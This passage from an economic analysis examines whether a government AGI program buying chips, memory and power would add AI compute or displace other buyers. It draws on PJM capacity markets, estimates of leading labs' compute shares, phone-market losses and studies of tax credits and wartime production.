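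A government could make the same mistake if it judged its power program by the size of its contracts, because buying a gigawatt from a profitable plant only changes who gets the electricity. A contract adds to supply when the plant would otherwise have closed or never opened.

### PJM's plan for long contracts

PJM plans to address the shortage by buying capacity under contracts of up to 15 years, separately from its ordinary auctions. The White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states backed the idea in January 2026. FERC largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months, mainly because of a dispute over who should pay. PJM then filed an amended version (PJM 2026). Sellers will submit offers in March 2027, and PJM will announce the results in May. Areas where demand from data centers and other large customers is growing fastest will pay the most.

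PJM is willing to pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt per day, the price July's auction would have reached without the cap. Under the new plan, it would pay this only to the plants it selects, so filling the whole 6,831-megawatt gap would cost at most about $1.4 billion a year. Removing the cap would have cost $13.3 billion for one year, most of it going to plants that were already running. A government that wants to add power for the least money should therefore pay for new plants directly, without raising the price for old ones.

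Even 15 years of payments at the maximum price may not be enough for a new gas plant. They total just over $3 million per megawatt, about what the plant costs to build, but at a 10 percent interest rate they are worth only about half that today. The developer would have to recover the rest by selling electricity. BNP Paribas's analysts also doubted that $555 would persuade anyone to build a large gas plant, so PJM may mostly attract batteries, upgrades and other cheaper projects.

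PJM may need the contracts less than it thought. Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported in November that analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers. At that level, the lower forecasts would remove about nine tenths of the shortage that the procurement is meant to fill, without any new power plants.

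The lower forecasts have also made the next ordinary auction controversial. Eight consumer advocates asked FERC in late November to delay it until PJM removes data centers from its demand forecast. Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026) reports the market monitor's estimate that holding the auction with the current forecast could cost customers an extra $5 billion to $10 billion. PJM refused to ask for a delay, arguing that removing this demand would leave it with too little capacity if the data centers are built. A government that committed early to particular sites would at least give PJM more reliable information than a developer still deciding where to build.

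### What a government could do about power

A government can probably increase the supply of power more than the supply of chips, because it largely controls the obstacles to expanding power. The United States cannot order TSMC to build a fab in Taiwan, but it can offer federal land, speed up environmental reviews and license reactors. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for data centers and power plants to run them.

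The US Department of Energy can also prevent existing plants from closing. Since May 2025, it has used emergency orders to keep two units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, running past their planned retirement. They can produce about 760 megawatts, more than the 525 megawatts of new capacity in July's auction, although old plants can be expensive to run.

The federal government owns a large power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which can build plants and set its own rates without permission from state regulators, so it would not have to rely on PJM's one-year prices. But Congress limits TVA's debt to $30 billion, and TVA has already borrowed much of that. Even the full $30 billion would buy only about 10 gigawatts of gas plants at current costs, so a large program would need more money from Congress.

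Even for a national project, federal power over the rest of the system is limited. US states decide where most power plants and transmission lines can go, and they regulate what households pay. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported in October that FERC had rejected PJM's rules for cutting off large customers that lack matching new generation, partly because the rules intruded on the states' authority. FERC can override a state's refusal of some major transmission lines, but it has hardly used that power.

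A more serious objection is that turbines and transformers are also in short supply. If the government buys a turbine that a utility has reserved for 2029, the government gets a power plant and the utility does not. Permits and land cannot prevent that displacement, but they can help the government get power without a new large turbine by keeping old plants open, upgrading reactors, adding batteries or using a closed coal plant's grid connection.

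The government could also agree to use less power when the grid is short. PJM's reserve target is meant to cover the few hours of highest demand, and an AI training run can pause during those hours. A data center that shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about 1 percent of its computing time. PJM might then be able to connect it without waiting for a power plant built mainly to cover those hours. This would be harder with AI systems that serve users around the clock.

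A turbine that the government takes from another buyer might still increase total AI compute. Most turbine customers are utilities that serve homes and ordinary businesses, so some of the turbines the government took would come from outside the AI industry, much as AI companies took logic wafers from phone makers. The country could then have more AI compute and higher electricity bills. Governors and consumer advocates are already fighting over those bills, and that fight may restrict a government more than the technical limits do.

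Money is probably the least useful thing a state program could contribute. Epoch AI's figure for Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle data center works out to about $32 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of gas plants costs around $3 billion, so even doubling that price would add less than 10 percent to the total. AI companies can afford that, and they lose far more when expensive chips sit unused. But they often cannot buy an earlier connection or a faster permit.

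### Whether power or chips limited AI in late 2026

Chips were probably still a tighter limit than power in late 2026, as CNAS had found in May, though not for every company. TSMC and SK hynix had far more demand than they could meet, whereas PJM's large capacity shortfalls are for the years beginning in June 2027 and June 2028. For the current year, PJM obtained slightly more capacity than its target, according to its *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025), although the market monitor, cited by Utility Dive, puts it about 210 megawatts short.

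A chip shortage may have contributed to the fall in utilities' forecasts of power demand, because companies that cannot get chips have less need for new data centers. But the forecasts could also have fallen because utilities removed duplicate projects or because local opposition stopped some. Conditions also vary by place. A company in northern Virginia that has chips but no grid connection is short of power, regardless of national conditions.

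Public money spent on power alone would therefore have added very little AI compute in 2026, because data centers need chips and electricity in nearly fixed proportions. It would have reduced some companies' costs and helped a few sites open sooner. Most of the benefit would have gone to other electricity customers.

Power could easily become the main limit on AI computing again. TSMC's new 3-nanometer fabs and SK hynix's new memory plants will start production in 2027 and 2028, and Europe 2031 forecasts that AI will need an average of almost 70 more gigawatts worldwide each year until 2031. GE Vernova plans to make turbines for about a third of that amount in 2028, and it has many customers outside AI. A gas plant ordered in early 2027 might not open until 2031 or later, so waiting for a shortage before acting would leave chips idle for years.

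The government could reduce that risk cheaply by approving sites, transmission lines and connections now, before it knows how many data centers will need them. Building the power plants too would be riskier, but still safer than building fabs. If a state AGI program ended early, utilities could sell the electricity to households and factories, while a fab designed for AI chips would have far fewer other customers.

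## Who gives way when chips and computing time are short

A state AGI program could displace many buyers without slowing the companies trying to build AGI, because those companies use only part of the world's AI compute. The chips a government bought might otherwise have been used to recommend videos on Instagram, and the memory in them might have gone into phones. The best guide to who would lose supply is who has already lost it during the AI boom, though a government has legal powers that the companies who got that supply did not.

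### How much compute the leading labs use

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The estimate covers what each developer used for research, training and serving customers, regardless of who owned the chips. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a figure for each developer. The table adds each developer's share of the world total under two assumptions about how many chips were running.

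| Lab | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
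| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which gives 1.64 million.

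The other estimates are weaker. The estimate for Anthropic starts with a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. Google and Meta do not say how they divide their chips between their AI labs and their other businesses, so in May Epoch AI assumed that each lab got roughly half of its company's chips.

The world total is uncertain too, because companies had not installed all of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from around three months to a few weeks during 2025, which supports the higher figure, but Nvidia may record sales before cloud companies receive the chips. "Less than half" is therefore likely but not certain.

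Smaller AI developers, companies running freely available models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics use some of the rest. Google's cloud business rents out about half of the company's AI compute or sells services that run on it. Google and Meta also use many chips to choose which ads and videos to show. A government might find it hard to outbid those two companies, since Epoch AI thinks better recommendations could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta.

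The leading labs have already started taking over compute from other companies. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A government could make a similar deal and have a large cluster within months, without adding any chips to the world total.

Epoch AI warned that this slack could disappear within a few years. In its example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

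In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending, their combined share of world capacity would rise from about 18 percent at the end of 2025 to 24 percent at the end of 2026.

But a state that buys new chips competes for new deliveries, and fast-growing companies get a larger share of those than of the existing stock. On the same assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic would account for about 28 percent of the compute added in 2026. A program that began buying in 2027 might therefore take most of its chips from users other than the leading labs, while one that began in 2030 could compete mainly with those labs.

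### Phones and computers

Buyers of phones and computers have had the clearest losses so far. IDC, a market research firm, attributes the record 22% drop in global smartphone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 to the cost of memory (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). It does not expect a recovery before 2028.

Forecasts for 2026 have changed during the year. In May, CNAS cited analysts who expected the phone market to shrink by 13 percent in 2026 and the PC market by 11 percent. In August, IDC forecast a record 16.7 percent fall in phone shipments, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* by Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026). By December, IDC expected phone shipments to fall 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* by Gangwar (2026). That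 would leave 2027 shipments at 953 million, the fewest since 2012 and about a quarter below 2025. PC shipments are also heading for their lowest level in more than twenty years, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

People who still buy phones are paying more for them. IDC's forecasts imply that the average price will rise from about $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027. Some of that increase probably comes from makers dropping their cheapest models, where memory makes up a larger share of the cost.

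Phone makers have nevertheless given up little memory relative to its price increase. If the 3.4-fold increase estimated earlier for SK hynix is typical, a 22 percent fall in phone shipments implies a demand elasticity of only about 0.2. The elasticity could be somewhat higher, because makers may also be putting less memory in each phone. At 0.2, the price would have to rise by about 70 percent for phone makers to give up another 10 percent of their memory, and every AI company buying at market prices would pay the increase too.

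For someone who cares only about AI compute, memory taken from phones counts as a gain. Nvidia has made a similar shift within its own business. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Nvidia canceled all its new gaming chips for 2026 and planned to cut production of some existing ones by up to 40 percent to free memory for AI chips. This moved supply from gamers to AI companies without TSMC or the memory makers adding capacity.

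### When Nvidia stopped making chips for China

Nvidia's brief loss of a very large order in March 2026 gives some idea of what would happen if a state placed one. In January, the US Commerce Department had begun to license sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and made roughly 250,000 more, then stopped production in early March because the Chinese government had not yet approved the imports.

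Nvidia reportedly shifted TSMC factory capacity from the Chinese order to Vera Rubin chips that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. If TSMC had had spare capacity, Nvidia could have made those chips without waiting for the Chinese order to fall through. The episode is therefore direct evidence that one large order can displace another. But only a few weeks later, Nvidia's chief executive said production for China would restart, and nobody outside the company knows how many extra Rubin chips resulted from the pause.

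IFP used three conditions to judge whether making H200s for China would take capacity from American customers: the H200s share an input with chips that Americans want, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone to American orders. IFP found strong evidence that new H200 production met all three in 2026, since the H200 competes with newer chips for wafers, memory and packaging.

IFP found only weak evidence that selling China the H200s already in Nvidia's warehouse would deprive Americans of them, because customers had moved to newer designs. Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. A government could therefore perhaps have bought several hundred thousand H200s then without displacing many orders. The chips would still have been useful, since the typical rent for an H200 rose from about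 $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025.

Ordering newly made H200s would have been a much worse choice. Each H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while Nvidia's newer B200 contains eight of the same kind. The memory for 100,000 H200s could therefore go into 75,000 B200s, which would have about 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s. IFP treats this as the maximum loss because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply. A state order for an older chip model could thus displace more than 100 percent of the computing power it adds.

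### The back of the queue

Even Nvidia, Broadcom and Google have not gotten all the TSMC capacity they wanted. IFP reports that some customers offered twice the normal price for advanced wafers. Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of what TSMC was expected to produce. Google can pay as much as almost anyone, so it probably fell short because it had reserved too little.

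A state AGI program would be a newer customer than any of these companies, so the government could easily be the one to give way. To avoid that, it would probably buy through Nvidia or a cloud company that had already reserved capacity. That supplier's customers with the weakest contracts, most likely startups and smaller cloud companies, would then get less. A DX rating would let the government move ahead of customers with stronger contracts too, much as priority contracts for COVID-19 vaccines displaced some other medicines.

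AI companies have also rationed computing time among their own users. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had begun limiting access at busy times. OpenAI had closed Sora, its video generator, to use the computing power for more profitable products, and GitHub had stopped accepting new subscriptions for its coding assistant.

A lab that lost chips to the state could protect its research for a while. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve users. If it lost 10 percent of the total, it could leave research untouched by cutting the compute that serves users by 20 percent. But it would lose revenue it needs to buy more chips, so its research would probably suffer later.

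### Researchers and existing government computers

CNAS warns that rising chip costs could price academic researchers out of the market. The Economist reported that the rent for an H100 rose by about 30 percent between November 2025 and April 2026. After a rise of that size, a fixed research grant would buy about 23 percent fewer hours at market rates.

Published research does not yet clearly show that academics have lost access to chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often open research papers name the AI chips they used. The count stopped growing in 2025, but the index projects a rise of 10.7 percent in 2026, to slightly above the 2024 peak. The measure is crude because a paper that used one chip for a day can count as much as one that used it for months, and papers come out long after the experiments. The world's AI compute has grown several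 times over since 2024, so academics may well have a smaller share of it even if they have not lost any chips.

Government money for these researchers is far too small to affect the market. If the National AI Research Resource spent its entire $30 million on H200s at $30,000 each, it would get 1,000 chips, or about one sixteen-thousandth of the AI compute running at the end of 2025.

The Department of Energy owns much more. Its three largest supercomputers, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, contain about 146,000 chips suited to AI. None of these chips is faster than an H100 at the 8-bit calculations used to compare AI chips, so the three machines together provide less than 1 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents. They also spend much of their time on other work, such as simulating nuclear weapons.

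In October 2025, the department announced a larger machine, Solstice, with a planned 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That would equal around 250,000 H100s, using Epoch AI's conversion of about 2.5 H100s per chip. Broadcom shipped eight times that much computing power for Google in the third quarter of 2026.

Even a government order equal to 1 percent of the chip market would be hard to detect in prices. With a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 0.3, it would raise prices by 2.5 percent, too little to distinguish from a 30 percent rise in rents over five months. Existing government purchases could therefore be displacing private buyers almost one for one without a detectable effect on prices. The lack of a visible price effect is not evidence that an Apollo-sized program, with a fifth of combined spending, would be harmless.

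### The dispute over Mythos

The government can also compete for computing time without buying chips. In April 2026, Anthropic was letting about 50 organizations, including the National Security Agency, use Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, but the White House objected.

White House officials opposed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model for two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They feared that more users would increase the risk of misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without making the model less useful to the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says that White House adviser David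 Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors.

Anthropic disagreed. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

The officials were probably right about Anthropic's biggest rivals. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI and three quarters as much as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, though more than Meta's lab or xAI. It was also clearly short of compute that December, when it was limiting subscribers at busy times and its service was down for an average of about half an hour a day.

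Anthropic's statement could still have been true of Mythos. Seventy more organizations might have needed only a small part of Anthropic's compute, and the company could have made room for them by slowing service for ordinary subscribers, with no noticeable effect on the National Security Agency.

No public evidence shows that any agency lost computing time, and officials might have objected over the security concern alone. But if the government did get priority on a private lab's chips, other users would immediately lose computing time, and that loss would not appear in chip sales or in estimates of who owns AI compute. A state program with its own data centers would make such conflicts less likely, if the labs let it run their models there.

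### How long chip allocation stays zero-sum

In May, CNAS called chip allocation "zero-sum" and expected the shortage to last at least through the end of 2026. That description fits newly made chips in 2026 well, because TSMC and the memory makers had almost no spare capacity.

Allocation of advanced wafers and memory was close to zero-sum across all the products that use them. It was less so for AI chips alone, because AI companies were still taking supply from other industries and so could gain as a group. IFP notes that if extra H200s took TSMC capacity from Apple, people who buy iPhones and Macs would lose out.

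In 2027, a new state order would probably still take almost all of its supply from other buyers, because suppliers have already planned that year's capacity and allocated much of it. AI companies will also have fewer wafers left to take from phone makers.

The zero-sum claim should become much weaker from about 2029, because a factory begun in response to an order in early 2027 would normally take at least two years to build. Suppliers could be investing more than they are. The Economist found that planned capital spending for 2026 at about 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and other data center equipment was 45 percent higher than in 2024, while the five biggest hyperscalers had raised theirs by 190 percent.

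Memory suppliers can still add capacity before the end of the decade, so long waiting lists do not prove that state orders would take memory from other customers throughout that period. An order for 2029 would do so only to the extent that SK hynix and its competitors chose not to build more.

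## Statistical studies of public demand and supply limits

No government has bought AI chips on a scale that would let economists measure the effect, but governments have often increased demand for machines, aircraft and scientists. Studies of those episodes differ on how much of the extra demand was met by extra output. Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how large the favored buyers were relative to their suppliers and how easily those suppliers could switch from making other things.

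### Tax credits and the price of machines

For most of the years from 1962 to 1986, American companies that bought equipment could subtract part of its cost from their taxes. This investment tax credit raised demand for machines, much as a state order would. Austan Goolsbee, in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1998), compared the credit with the prices of 22 types of equipment and found that prices rose when the credit became more generous. By his estimate, a 10 percent credit raised equipment prices by about 7 percent, according to Hassett and Hubbard (1998), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*

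That figure implies a displaced share of 70 percent. If a 10 percent credit raises the price by 7 percent, the buyer's own cost falls by only about 3 percent. Output has to rise by as much as purchases do, so 7 times the supply elasticity must equal 3 times the demand elasticity. The displaced share is 70 percent for any pair of elasticities in that ratio. Hassett and Hubbard use a demand elasticity of 0.6, which would make the supply elasticity about 0.26.

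Hassett and Hubbard doubted Goolsbee's result. Two series that both drift for decades can look related by chance, so they compared yearly changes in prices with yearly changes in taxes. The relationship disappeared in Goolsbee's own data. They also found no link between tax changes and equipment prices in 12 rich countries. Finally, they looked for a long-run relationship, which yearly changes can miss if prices respond slowly, and did not find one.

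Whelan (1999), in *Tax Incentives, Material Inputs, and the Supply Curve for Capital Equipment*, offered a more concrete explanation. Congress strengthened the credit in the mid-1970s, just as the oil shock was making energy and materials more expensive. In Whelan's data for 1961 to 1994, equipment prices were 0.30 percent higher for each extra percentage point of credit. Once he accounted for what each industry paid for materials and energy, they were 0.25 percent lower. A subsidy that lowers prices makes little sense, but the estimate was almost exactly zero when he also allowed prices to adjust slowly.

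In *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2019) reproduced Goolsbee's result with his original data, but found little or no effect on equipment prices with revised data through 2009. Goolsbee's 7 percent estimate is therefore probably much too high for ordinary machinery.

### Why steady prices can hide displacement

Even if the critics are right about prices, the world may not have made more machines. Hassett and Hubbard put the United States at about 21 percent of world investment. With their demand elasticity, a 10 percent American credit would raise American demand by 6 percent and world demand by a little over 1 percent. If the world's factories could not make any extra machines, the world price would still have to rise by only about 2 percent, because buyers everywhere would cut back a little. American companies would get more machines, all at the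 expense of foreign buyers, and the price increase might be hard to detect in American data.

House and colleagues found that a subsidy worth one percentage point raised American purchases of equipment by 1.8 to 2.0 percent but American production by only 1.1 to 1.2 percent, with imports making up most of the difference. Their data do not show whether foreign factories produced more or sold less to customers elsewhere, so the share of the extra purchases that came from new world production could be anywhere from the share met by added American production to 100 percent.

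Buildings are a useful comparison because nobody can import them. House and colleagues found some evidence that tax subsidies raised the price of business structures, though the size of the effect varied a lot with the method. A state AGI program would face the same problem with power plants and data center buildings, which contractors have to build on site.

Importing more AI chips would not help much, even though they are easy to ship, because American companies already buy most of the world's supply and relatively few foreign buyers are left to give up theirs. Hassett and Hubbard also assumed plenty of idle capacity. If factories around the world were as busy as American ones in 1997, about 19 percent of capacity was unused, and the extra demand from the credit would have used only about 6 percent of that idle capacity. By contrast, an Apollo-sized AI program would add spending equal to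 about a quarter of private spending in an industry whose most advanced factories are full.

Whelan's argument applies even less well to AI chips. He checked whether equipment makers were big enough to push up the price of their inputs, and found that none of the 22 industries bought as much as 6 percent of what its suppliers made, on average. But the leading designers of AI chips use nearly all the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Whelan described an exception in which every tractor needs steel from one particular mill, so more demand for tractors could strain that mill and raise the price of its steel. AI chips depend on TSMC in roughly this way.

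Whelan also concluded that new competitors could enter the equipment business freely, which kept prices close to costs. New competitors cannot freely enter advanced chipmaking. Because TSMC rations its wafers, a researcher using Goolsbee's approach might find that big orders barely moved wafer prices and wrongly conclude that supply was elastic.

### When builders can switch products

The highest estimates of supply elasticity come from a tax break that Congress passed in 2002 and enlarged in 2003. Bonus depreciation let companies deduct 30 percent, and later 50 percent, of the cost of eligible investments immediately instead of over many years. It was worth most for long-lived assets such as telephone lines and farm buildings, but assets that companies had to write off over more than 20 years were not eligible. House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, predicted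 how much companies would have invested in each type of asset without the tax break and compared the predictions with actual investment. Investment rose sharply in the types that gained most, and House and Shapiro estimated a supply elasticity between 6 and 14.

With a demand elasticity of 1, those figures would mean that new production met 86 to 93 percent of a state order. But House and Shapiro derived them by assuming that prices rose by the full value of the subsidy, not by measuring the price change. A company that expects to use a building for 40 years doesn't much care whether it builds this year or next, so it will rush to build while the subsidy lasts. Demand is then so responsive that buyers bid the price up by the full value of the subsidy, whether or not supply is elastic. On this view, even if Goolsbee had been right about prices, a price rise after a temporary subsidy would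 not show how much supply responded.

House and Shapiro could not test the assumption with price data, because the tax break was worth at most 5 percent of an asset's cost and their price predictions were typically off by 10 to 20 percent. Prices could have risen by the full value of the tax break or not at all. Cohen and Cummins studied the same tax break and concluded that it did not work. House and Shapiro replied that Cohen and Cummins had compared two groups of assets that both gained very little from it.

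The more serious difficulty in applying this result to AI is that the extra output may have been diverted from other construction. House and Shapiro suggest that contractors who normally put up non-qualifying buildings could easily have switched to farm buildings while the tax break lasted. The supply of one narrow product can therefore be extremely elastic while total construction barely changes. Similarly, TSMC made the supply of AI chips look responsive in 2024 and 2025 by shifting wafers from phone chips, but by 2027 it will have little capacity left to shift.

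The same theory implies that a short state program could have a very high displaced share, because private buyers would wait for prices to fall again. Much of the displacement would then be purchases delayed until after the program ended. This may describe some buyers of power equipment and buildings, but it fits AI chips badly, since House and Shapiro's reasoning works best when a year's purchases are small compared with what companies already own. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so that year's purchases were larger than the entire stock at its start, and an AI lab that waited a year would fall far behind.

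Goolsbee returned to the subject in *Taxes and the Quality of Capital* (2004) and estimated a supply elasticity of about one. He also found that tax subsidies led companies to buy better machines rather than more of them. Better chips do count as more AI compute, because H100-equivalents measure speed. But a government would probably also want the newest chips, which private labs are already waiting for.

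### Aircraft plants at full stretch

All these studies take a factory's productivity as given, but a busy factory might find ways to make more with the same resources. Ilzetzki (2023) tested this in *Learning by Necessity*, using monthly Second World War records from 61 American aircraft plants that made 83 models.

The military gave orders to the plants it expected to do well, so the fact that plants with more orders became more productive doesn't show that the orders caused the gains. Ilzetzki therefore used the mix of aircraft that commanders wanted. When commanders wanted more bombers, a bomber plant got more orders for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. He predicted each production line's output from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft.

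When demand rose by 1 percent, productivity at an average aircraft plant rose by about a third of a percent. This estimate measures output in planes rather than dollars and adjusts for the extra floor space, workers and shifts. The gain over the following year was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were running their facilities hardest when the war began. In an earlier version (2021), Ilzetzki estimated the average effect at 0.2 percent, so its size is less certain than its direction. The abstract of the published version (2024) reports the same pattern.

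Before the war, the plants built aircraft almost by hand, to each customer's specifications. Under pressure, they adopted standard parts and assembly lines, with help from car industry managers. Plants that were short of capacity outsourced about 10 percent of their production hours within six months of a surge in demand, while plants with more spare capacity did not increase their outsourcing. Managers in the busiest plants also worked harder to keep employees from staying home or quitting.

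If a third of the added output came from higher productivity, the other two thirds needed more workers and buildings. Even if all of them came from other uses, roughly a third of a wartime aircraft order would have been a net addition to output. This calculation is crude, partly because Ilzetzki compared plants with each other. His estimate understates the gain for the industry as a whole if plants learned from their neighbors, and overstates it if the busiest plants hired the best managers away from the others.

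Chipmakers have far less room to raise output under pressure than aircraft makers had in 1940. Aircraft makers could copy methods that car companies had used for decades, but TSMC has no other industry to learn from about running a fab. It has also already done much of what a plant under pressure would do, such as delaying maintenance and converting older equipment. And because TSMC was turning customers away before any state program arrived, one more order would add little pressure to produce more. Producers of high-bandwidth memory may have more room to improve, since they may have more left to learn about each new generation.

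New buildings at aircraft plants also came into use much faster than chip fabs do. Ilzetzki found that the floor space in use lagged spending on buildings by about nine months.

### What the rest of the wartime economy gave up

Gillian Brunet used World War II military contracts to compare states that received more war spending with states that received less. Marginal Revolution's *Did World War II pull America out of the Great Depression?* (2024) quotes her published estimates that each dollar of spending raised personal income by 34 cents over two years and 49 cents over three. Larger surges in spending had proportionally smaller effects.

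The 2018 version of Brunet's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The fiscal multiplier during World War II* (2020), found that war production directly displaced civilian manufacturing, which helps explain why local incomes rose so little while aircraft output rose sharply. People also saved or paid in taxes about three quarters of the income that the spending created, so they bought little more from local businesses. Brunet's income figures covered everyone in the state, including people whose civilian work had disappeared, so they reflected losses that Ilzetzki's aircraft counts did not.

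Brunet's 34 cents is a measure of personal income, which leaves out some of what an economy produces, and Brunet thinks the effect on total output could be as much as 50 percent larger. A contract can also pay for parts made in another state. For these reasons, the figure should not be used in the displaced-share formula as a net new share of 34 percent. Her findings are better evidence of what happens outside the favored industry. Buyers of phones and computers during the AI boom have been in a position like that of wartime civilians, and a state program that relied on the same factories would probably cost them more.

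Other studies of military spending found much larger local effects. Nakamura and Steinsson (2011), in *Fiscal Stimulus in a Monetary Union*, estimated that when a region received an extra dollar of military procurement relative to other regions, its output rose by about $1.50 relative to theirs. Pallante (2026) re-examined that result and found a smaller effect, still above one dollar. Because these estimates compare regions, and a region can gain partly by attracting workers and business from its neighbors, a result above one dollar does not rule out displacement in the country as a whole. Brunet's much lower figures are a better guide to the effects of spending during a shortage, because they come from an economy that was close to full employment and had turned its civilian factories over to the war.

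### Scientists and chip factories

A state AGI program would also compete for researchers. In another 1998 paper, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers, most clearly in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. It takes years to train a physicist, so part of the money paid for higher salaries rather than more research. Private companies also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford fewer researchers.

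Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in rich countries and on individual French companies. They studied changes in defense research budgets, which governments mostly set for military reasons. When a government paid for more research in an industry, companies in that industry also spent more of their own money on research. These companies also employed more researchers, so higher pay did not explain all of the increase in spending.

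Both findings could hold at once. An industry that wins defense contracts can hire researchers away from other industries, and over several years universities can train more of them. But Moretti and colleagues use "crowding in" to mean an increase in private research, which in AI would raise demand for chips. If a state program persuaded private labs to expand, they would bid harder for the same wafers and memory. Private spending could rise while each lab got less compute than it would have without the program.

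*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) concluded that government support had been vital to the chip industry's growth. People often defend chip subsidies by arguing that manufacturers get better with practice, so early public orders make later chips cheaper. The paper's preliminary estimates of this learning by doing were smaller than people commonly believe. Much of the learning also crossed borders, partly because chip designers work with manufacturers in several countries. A state that paid an American fab to gain experience would therefore also benefit fabs abroad. That would help the world's supply of AI compute, but it weakens the case for expecting one large order to make later American chips much cheaper.

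Only this study in the group deals with chip factories, and it does not estimate how much output rises when a government places a large order. House and colleagues left computers out of their main price and output estimates because computer prices had changed so much as technology improved.

### Putting the estimates into the formula

Three of the studies imply supply elasticities that can be used in the displaced-share formula. The table combines these supply elasticities with the same two demand elasticities as before.

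| Estimate | Supply elasticity | Net new share if demand elasticity is 1 | Net new share if demand elasticity is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee's 1998 price effect | 0.26 | 20% | 46% |
| Goolsbee's 2004 estimate | about 1 | 50% | 77% |
| House and Shapiro | 6–14 | 86–93% | 95–98% |

The lowest figure, a supply elasticity of 0.26, may be the most relevant to AI chips in the short run, even though it is probably wrong for the machines Goolsbee studied. His critics showed that the price of a tractor or a lathe does not rise much when one country subsidizes it, because there are many producers, imports and idle factories. TSMC's customers have none of these in 2027. The figure also falls within the one-year range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the recent behavior of chip and memory makers suggests. The match is partly luck, but it shows that the range is not absurdly low compared with the older estimates.

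For a program that gave suppliers four years to respond, an elasticity of about 1 is a reasonable middle estimate. This estimate is more plausible for memory than for logic wafers, because the three memory makers risk losing customers to one another if they don't expand, while TSMC has no close rival.

House and Shapiro's figures apply to the data center's building. A contractor can switch from warehouses to data centers about as easily as from other buildings to barns, so a state program could probably get the building without displacing much AI computing. But this would do little to reduce total displacement. In the earlier example, chips and memory make up 60 percent of a data center's cost. If their supply elasticity is 0.26 and everything else has an elasticity of 10, the elasticity for the whole data center is only about 0.42. With fixed private budgets, about 30 percent of the computing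 power the state bought would be new, and private buyers would lose the other 70 percent.

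## Past state programs that built capacity or displaced other buyers

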